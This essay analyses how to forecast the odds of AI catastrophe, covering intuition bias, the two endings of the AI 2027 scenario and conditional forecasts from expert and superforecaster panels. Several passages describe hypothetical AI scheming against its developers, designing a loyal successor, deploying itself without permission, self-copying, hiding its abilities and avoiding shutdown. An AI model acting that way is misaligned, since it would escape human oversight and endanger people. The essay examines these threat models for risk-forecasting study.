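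Carlsmith has described having this difficulty himself. He accepted the arguments for taking AI risk seriously years before he felt any fear. He could picture burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but almost nothing when he thought about an AI catastrophe. He remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was supposed to picture it covered in computers. When he asked someone at the institute where he worked how to imagine AI killing everybody, he was told "whirling knives". Part of him kept expecting life to stay normal, and he used to take this as a sign that the arguments might be wrong.

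He now gives that feeling less weight because, when much better chatbots arrived, he felt shocked by progress he had consciously expected. When people are surprised by events they expected, their intuition hasn't reflected everything they know. He compares this to young men who go to war knowing that some of their friends will die, but who feel the truth of it only in the trenches.

Probability theory limits how likely such shocks can be. If a person's estimates are consistent, there is at most a 50% chance that their probability for something will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, but suspects they would say 10% after meeting a truly superhuman machine, should think such a meeting quite unlikely. If they expect one within a few years, either their 1% is too low or their future fear will be excessive. Carlsmith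 tends to trust the later judgement because it will rest on more evidence, but he concedes that being close to a danger can also distort judgement. For example, a person with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane.

Some increases in worry are predictable and reasonable. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and that one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of dying is 8%. Halfway there, a sign will announce if the river is clear. If no sign appears, the risk rises to 10%. The traveller expected this, and their estimate of how dangerous a waterfall would be hasn't changed. A person who believes that transformative AI will probably arrive may likewise grow slightly more worried as it gets closer. But if their estimate of the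 risk jumps from 8% to 50%, they must also have come to think that the AI would be more dangerous if it arrived.

Expecting life to stay normal makes a benign future with transformative AI seem more likely only when people mistake it for a future without transformative AI. That mistake is easy to make. Most people can picture a family eating dinner in 2045, but it is much harder to picture who is really running the country, which is what would make the future benign.

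### One story with two endings

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes two scenarios that share most of their plot, one ending in disaster and the other in success. In both, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. By the autumn of 2027 the company has an AI that is better than the best human researchers, and its staff find evidence that this AI is working against them. A small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it while China catches up.

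| | "Race" ending | "Slowdown" ending |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | The committee keeps using the AI | The committee stops to investigate |
| The suspect AI | It designs a successor that is loyal to it | The company shuts it down and trains replacements whose reasoning people can read |
| The result | AI kills humanity with biological weapons | The committee controls an obedient superintelligence |

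A reader may doubt almost everything before the vote, including the dates, the theft and the speed of the research. Those doubts count equally against both endings, and any later revision of the dates would affect both equally.

What remains is a judgement about the vote and its consequences. The story can give the impression that the vote decides everything, because the cautious choice ends well and the reckless one ends in extinction. But there are four possible combinations, and the story tells only two of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the committee slows down, a 60% chance that things go well if it does, and a 20% chance that they go well if it doesn't:

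| | Goes well | Goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Committee slows down | 30% | 20% |
| Committee races on | 10% | 40% |

The two endings in the story cover 70% of the probability. In the other 30%, the committee either slows down and fails anyway or races on and gets lucky. A reader who forgets these cases will overestimate how much caution achieves, and will put the chance of a good result at 50% when it works out to 40%.

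Readers could also dispute whether the slowdown ending is benign. Humanity survives, but only a very small committee of people gives the orders. If everyone else has no real say, most of humanity has lost control of its fate, even though people rather than a machine hold that control. A forecaster who counts this ending as a success should count similar endings as successes in every other scenario.

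### Asking about both outcomes in the same way

Most of these biases can favor either outcome. Breaking an outcome into steps and multiplying their probabilities makes it seem less likely, whether it is good or catastrophic. Vivid causes and long lists of possibilities make either outcome seem more likely. But the habit of expecting ordinary life nearly always makes the benign future seem more likely than the evidence supports. The ease of describing destruction may partly offset this habit, at least among people who think about AI for a living.

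Small changes to a question can prevent much of this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. When other students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, the share making this mistake fell to 31%. When students estimated how many men out of 100 instead of a percentage, it fell to 25%. With both changes, it was 11%.

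A forecaster could ask about AI in the same way, by imagining 100 worlds in which transformative AI has arrived and counting those in which people keep control. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities that are about equally specific, so good outcomes and catastrophes should each get a similar number of named routes, described in similar detail, and a line for "some other way". Suppose the forecaster counts 20 worlds in which researchers solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, 15 in which people and other AIs keep dangerous systems in check, and 25 that turn out well in some other way. The other 40 end in catastrophe. A hostile AI might seize power in 15 of them, people might gradually hand over control in another 15, and 10 might go wrong in some other way.

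The odds are 60 to 40, and the forecaster can now see where they come from. If the 25 worlds and the 10 worlds on the last lines were swapped, the odds would be 45 to 55, and catastrophe would be more likely even though the number for each named route stayed the same.

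## What forecasters say once advanced AI is assumed

The participants in the 2023 study answered several questions about what would follow if AI became very capable, though they didn't count good and bad worlds in this way. Their answers help show whether the skeptics gave low forecasts because they doubted such AI would arrive or because they expected it to go well.

### Powerful AI by 2100

The skeptics had little doubt that AI would outdo people at most cognitive work. Their median probability that somebody would develop "powerful AI" by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. If an AI-caused existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, the risk assuming such AI is:

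Skeptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = 0.13%

Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 = 23%

The odds of avoiding an existential catastrophe are then about 750 to 1 for the skeptics and 3.4 to 1 for the concerned group.

This is only an illustration, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. Group medians can look inconsistent even before anyone divides them. One person's overall probability of catastrophe has to lie between their probabilities if some event does and doesn't happen. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for quick forecasts of catastrophe depending on whether METR would find dangerous abilities in AI, the concerned group's medians were 20% if it did and 12% if it didn't. Both are below the group's median of 25% at the start of the study.

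Still, quirks of this kind can't explain the difference between 0.13% and 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two imaginary people who disagree only about the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. One puts it at 99% and the other at 1%. Their overall forecasts of an AI catastrophe are 60% and 1%, but both would say 60% if they knew AGI was coming. The two camps in the study look like the reverse of this pair, since they agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive but disagreed about what would happen next.

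"Powerful AI" may be too weak an assumption. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop it but not deploy it widely, and excluding those worlds raises the skeptics' conditional risk only to about 0.17%. But the skeptics also expected people to remain better at many important tasks, so they might not consider even widely used powerful AI transformative. If a skeptic gave only a 1% chance that machines that fully surpass people would arrive by 2100, and thought all the danger came from those machines, an overall risk of 0.12% would mean a 12% risk if they arrived. That would be consistent with the 90% forecast for powerful AI.

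The 2100 deadline also matters, because two forecasters who agree on how dangerous transformative AI is could still give very different answers if they expect it at different times. Suppose it carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year once it exists. The risk by 2100 is then about 42% if it arrives in 2045, but only about 5% if it arrives in 2095.

### A year of 15% growth

The study also asked about a more demanding condition, that in some year by 2070 global output would be more than 15% above its previous annual peak. A rebound from a slump wouldn't count. The median skeptic gave such growth a 2% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 43%. Participants also estimated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 with and without such growth.

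| | With such growth | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' median risk | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Concerned group's median risk | 26% | 19.75% |

The skeptics' median is five times as high with growth as without it, while the concerned group's is only about 1.3 times as high. This is roughly what one would expect if doubt about drastic change was holding the skeptics' forecasts down. The concerned group's median is about 200 times the skeptics' without the growth and still about 50 times with it. In percentage points, the gap widens from just under 20 to 25.5.

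The skeptics also seem to place most of the small risk they see outside these boom years. Using the medians again, 2% × 0.5% is 0.01%, about a tenth of their total. For the concerned group, the same calculation puts about half the risk in worlds with explosive growth.

Across both camps, ten participants associated such growth with a higher risk of existential catastrophe, eight associated it with a lower risk, and four saw no effect. In the concerned group, six members would lower their risk forecasts given such growth and five would raise them, even though the group's median forecast is higher with growth than without.

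Vincent was one of the forecasters who would raise their risk estimates if the economy grew rapidly. He put the risk at 60% with growth of 15% a year and about 14% without it, because he thought economically useful AI and world-ending AI would have a lot in common. Growth that fast would be a sign that very capable machines had arrived. Hank, a skeptic, added that a world sharing the same AI-made technology might be more vulnerable if something went wrong with it.

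Stella moved in the opposite direction, forecasting a 1% chance of catastrophe with the growth and about 20% without it. She noted that the question's rules excluded output from AI outside human control, so output could jump by 15% only if people had built extremely productive AI and were controlling it. For catastrophe to follow, a later, stronger system would probably have to defeat the control methods that had worked so far, and the earlier systems would have to be unable to help develop new ones. Xander, also from the concerned group, would lower a forecast of 35% to about 25% because humanity would by then have survived a year with such machines.

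Flint saw hardly any connection between a boom and extinction. He thought extinction would come from AI with badly wrong goals, and that a boom would be little evidence of what those goals are.

Vincent and Stella may not disagree very much about AI. Vincent took the growth as evidence that transformative AI exists, and Stella took it as evidence that transformative AI exists and obeys people. Her reading follows the rules more closely, but it assumes much of the benign future. That makes the question a poor test of the conditional odds, and the medians of 0.50% and 26% may be too low as estimates of the risk from transformative AI itself. The worlds without growth are also a mixture, including some where AI never has much effect, some where it spreads slowly, and some where it kills everyone before output has time to jump.

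### Thirty-seven conditions

The growth question concerned one of 37 events that participants considered in this way, nearly all with deadlines around 2030. No event raised the skeptics' median forecast above about 1.5% or lowered the concerned participants' median below 2%.

The condition closest to runaway progress was that an AI, without being asked, writes software better than itself at writing AI software and deploys it without permission. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.21% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't, compared with 30% and 21% for the concerned group. This condition is alarming in a way that the growth question isn't, because it implies that something has already escaped human oversight, yet the skeptics' figure only about doubled.

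One of the events, an AI solving one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, has since happened. Patel pointed out in November 2026 that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem that year. The median concerned participant had put the risk at 20% if this happened and 23.75% if it didn't. The median skeptic had put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. If they meant these answers, the news should hardly have changed either camp's forecast, although it is striking evidence that very capable AI is arriving. This is consistent with treating whether such AI arrives and whether it is dangerous as separate questions.

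People do not always predict their own reactions well, though. The median concerned participant put the risk at 21% whether or not a US law required tests of AI systems before release. But three members of that group lowered their forecasts during the study because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

One skeptic noticed a problem of this kind midway through the project. They had started with a forecast of one in a hundred million, then realised that they had about an even chance of changing it within seven years and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They decided the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

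### Outcomes short of extinction

The camps look much closer when the question covers more than extinction and near-extinction. In a survey on what might happen by 2100, participants divided their probabilities among outcomes that included human well-being, measured by how people in the median country rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The figure for 2020 to 2022 was about 5.7.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
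|---|---|---|
| AI deployed, no disaster, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| AI deployed, no disaster, well-being between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| AI deployed, well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse it | 4% | 2% |
| AI deployed, well-being below 4, mainly because of the AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |
| AI more than halves the population without causing extinction | 1% | 5% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |

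The concerned group was much more hopeful about the best outcome than the skeptics were. Its members tended to expect either a wonderful future or a terrible one. The skeptics gave extinction a low probability, but they thought life with AI would most likely be about as good as it is now rather than much better.

We can use the survey to estimate rough odds closer to those this comparison needs. The first two rows, which cover the good outcomes, add up to 39% for the skeptics and 48% for the concerned group. Participants also gave a single probability that at least one of the bad outcomes, including every kind of AI-caused extinction, would happen before 2100. The medians were 7.6% for the skeptics and 35% for the concerned group. The odds of a good outcome against a bad one are therefore about 5 to 1 for the skeptics and 1.4 to 1 for the concerned group. The skeptics' 750 to 1 odds applied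 only to extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

These odds share the others' weakness of combining medians from separate answers. They also leave out whether people can still change how their world is run, which distinguishes a benign future from a catastrophic one. People might rate their lives 9 out of 10 under machines they couldn't influence, or 3 out of 10 in a badly run world they could still change.

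The median probability that at least one of the bad outcomes would occur in the next thousand years was 30% among the skeptics, mostly after 2100, and 40% among the concerned group. This seems to suggest that the two groups disagree mostly about timing. The concerned group put only 3% on the century after 2100 and 1% on the eight centuries after that, presumably because its members thought the matter would be settled by 2100.

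But the two groups probably had different disasters in mind. In the forecasts for 2100, extinction scenarios make up about two thirds of the concerned group's bad outcomes and less than 1% of the skeptics'. If the skeptics' later forecasts followed the same pattern, the two groups would agree that AI may well make the world much worse but disagree about whether it will kill everyone.

There is a different ambiguity in the question about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The question described this as AI being at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Someone who gives a date thinks that displacement will more likely than not have happened by then. So the typical skeptic expected humans to lose their position eventually, but also gave a 70% chance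 that none of the listed bad outcomes would happen within a thousand years.

These answers are consistent only if displacement can turn out well, as some participants said it could. Displacement might mean that AI systems make nearly all the decisions but faithfully represent people, or that people have gradually merged with machines. It might also mean that AI rules kindly and nobody can remove it, which is a catastrophic future by the definition used here. The survey didn't separate these possibilities, so we can't tell how many skeptics expected a benign future.

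The skeptics and the concerned group may disagree only about whether and when machines far more powerful than people will exist, and not about how risky they would be. If the median skeptic gives displacement a 60% chance over the thousand years, and every bad outcome depends on it, the risk assuming displacement would be 30% ÷ 60%, or 50%. If the concerned group gives displacement a 90% chance, its figure would be 44%, which is close to the skeptics'. However, some of the bad outcomes require only a government that misuses ordinary AI. Those outcomes don't depend on displacement, so excluding them would lower the skeptics' figure.

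The growth question gives the opposite impression, because the camps' forecasts still differed by a factor of fifty after assuming a drastic change. Overall, the camps seem to disagree both about how powerful AI will become and when, and about what would happen after that. The skeptics' forecast for this century is low partly because they expect weaker machines and a later arrival, and partly, probably in large part, because they think people would keep strong AI from killing them. Only the second reason makes catastrophe less likely once transformative AI exists, and it rests on the arguments about goals, difficulty and human responses, which don't depend on how strange a catastrophe would be.

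### Larger groups

The 22 people in the study were chosen from opposite ends of the debate, so a larger sample is a useful comparison. The institute's 2022 tournament had 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to a post by the institute and Rose Hadshar. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, hardly changed either side's forecasts.

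These are overall forecasts, so they already include doubt about whether very capable AI will arrive, and the tournament can't tell us how much.

Its successor, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is more helpful. In this three-year project, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026. The panel considered AGI that could outperform a very good professional (one better than 90% of colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and superforecasters also said 80%. If it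 did arrive, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

By 2026, the experts and the superforecasters, who are the forecasters with the best records, had almost the same view of the arrival of advanced AI. Both groups had also raised their forecasts of AI's importance in 2040. They used a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which electricity is an example of level 8 and the rise of humans is the example for level 10. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

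In the next survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the risk of catastrophe under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe meant that AI led to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert's answers were:

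| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is the closest of these conditions to transformative AI. It covers physical as well as cognitive work, so a skeptic can't answer it while imagining machines that are still bad at physical tasks. The 10% probability of mass death this century is far above the skeptics' 0.50% in the growth question. Some of the difference must arise because killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than causing extinction or permanent collapse.

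The "slow" column assumes slow progress only until 2030. If the same panel is right about AGI, very capable AI will probably arrive later in the century in many of the slow worlds too. Suppose it does so in three quarters of them and accounts for all of the 2% risk. The risk given a late arrival would then be about 2.7%, compared with 10% for an arrival by 2030. On these assumptions, the fivefold increase from 2% to 10% mostly reflects the added danger of getting such AI early. As a reason for that danger, forecasters on both sides wrote that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

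Deaths are only part of what could go wrong. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same. This suggests that many futures outside the 10% would be far from safe, though it isn't a forecast of permanent loss of control, since authoritarian governments can fall.

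Smaller projects have used other conditions. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how society would change after several hypothetical advances (METR, *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration*, 2025). The project grew out of a disagreement about whether AI that could automate AI research would transform the economy. A condition based on what AI can do avoids some of the trouble with one based on economic growth, since it doesn't require people to have the machines under control. But the project was a pilot with 18 participants, so its results can't show what experts in general believe.

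### How far to trust these numbers

None of these forecasters has a track record on questions of this kind. In one large forecasting competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by their coauthor Philip Tetlock in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of political question, although they were much less accurate over 25 years than over two. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts about subjects that change slowly, such as borders, but less so for AI, which has changed faster.

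AI's recent progress shows the difficulty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The solution that Patel mentioned came the following year. People who expected it in the 2030s were probably imagining slower progress when they answered other questions as well, although the early solution doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong.

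*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts from the 2022 tournament and found that no group was clearly more accurate, but the check covers only a small part of what we want to know. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. Even if one group had been far more accurate, skill at predicting the price of solar power in 2024 might have little to do with skill at judging what a superhuman machine would do.

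Conditional forecasts are harder still to check. If AI progress by 2030 turns out to be slow, nobody will learn whether 10% was a good estimate for the rapid scenario. If progress is rapid, forecasters will have only one outcome to compare it with, and one safe century would fit a forecast of 10% almost as well as a forecast of 0.1%.

People also make mistakes when they make conditional forecasts. Besides the six sets of forecasts that contradicted themselves, Rosenberg and colleagues excluded seven that implied that catastrophe was impossible or certain if the event didn't happen. Together these were only 2% of the total, which is quite good. But passing the test shows only that the forecasts are consistent with each other, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that random guesses would sometimes pass it.

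A more serious problem is that two people can accept the same condition and imagine very different worlds. For example, if METR found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, Ume, a concerned participant, would cut a forecast of 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system with these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them, so a system that did reveal them was probably on our side. Kim, a skeptic, would go from 0.02% to 5%, ending up more worried than Ume, because Kim pictured an AI that spread like a virus and that nobody could hunt down. James, another skeptic, thought the finding might mean little because an AI could meet the criteria while barely having the abilities.

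Participants could also read "if this happens" as asking about the event's effects alone or about the circumstances likely to surround it. For example, strict AI laws might reduce the risk, but their existence might also mean that something frightening had happened first. A forecaster could therefore become more worried on hearing about the laws without thinking them harmful. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took the surrounding circumstances into account in this way, so we can't infer from the answers what any event would cause.

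The 80% AGI forecast is a forecast of what most panel members will one day say. Even the organisers can make mistakes with questions that involve predicting other people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute mishandled the framing of an earlier one, and corrected its report after commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* noticed the error.

The forecasts aren't fully independent either. One skeptic doubled a forecast only because most other participants had given higher ones. Eleven people who discuss a question for two months provide less evidence than eleven who have never met, and even hundreds of panelists can overlook the same things if they read the same arguments.

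Some researchers doubt that views like these should be expressed as a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. Your confidence that a star will come up could be 1/6, counting only the side you know about. But if the question is whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because four sides might have one. The centre argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and recommends reporting both kinds of number.

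A forecaster might imagine 100 worlds in which transformative AI has arrived, and have good reasons to expect 20 to be benign and 15 to be catastrophic, but no idea about the other 65. The probability of a benign future would then be between 20% and 85%. To give a single number, the forecaster would have to guess how many of the 65 would be benign, and two people with the same evidence could end up on opposite sides of 50%.
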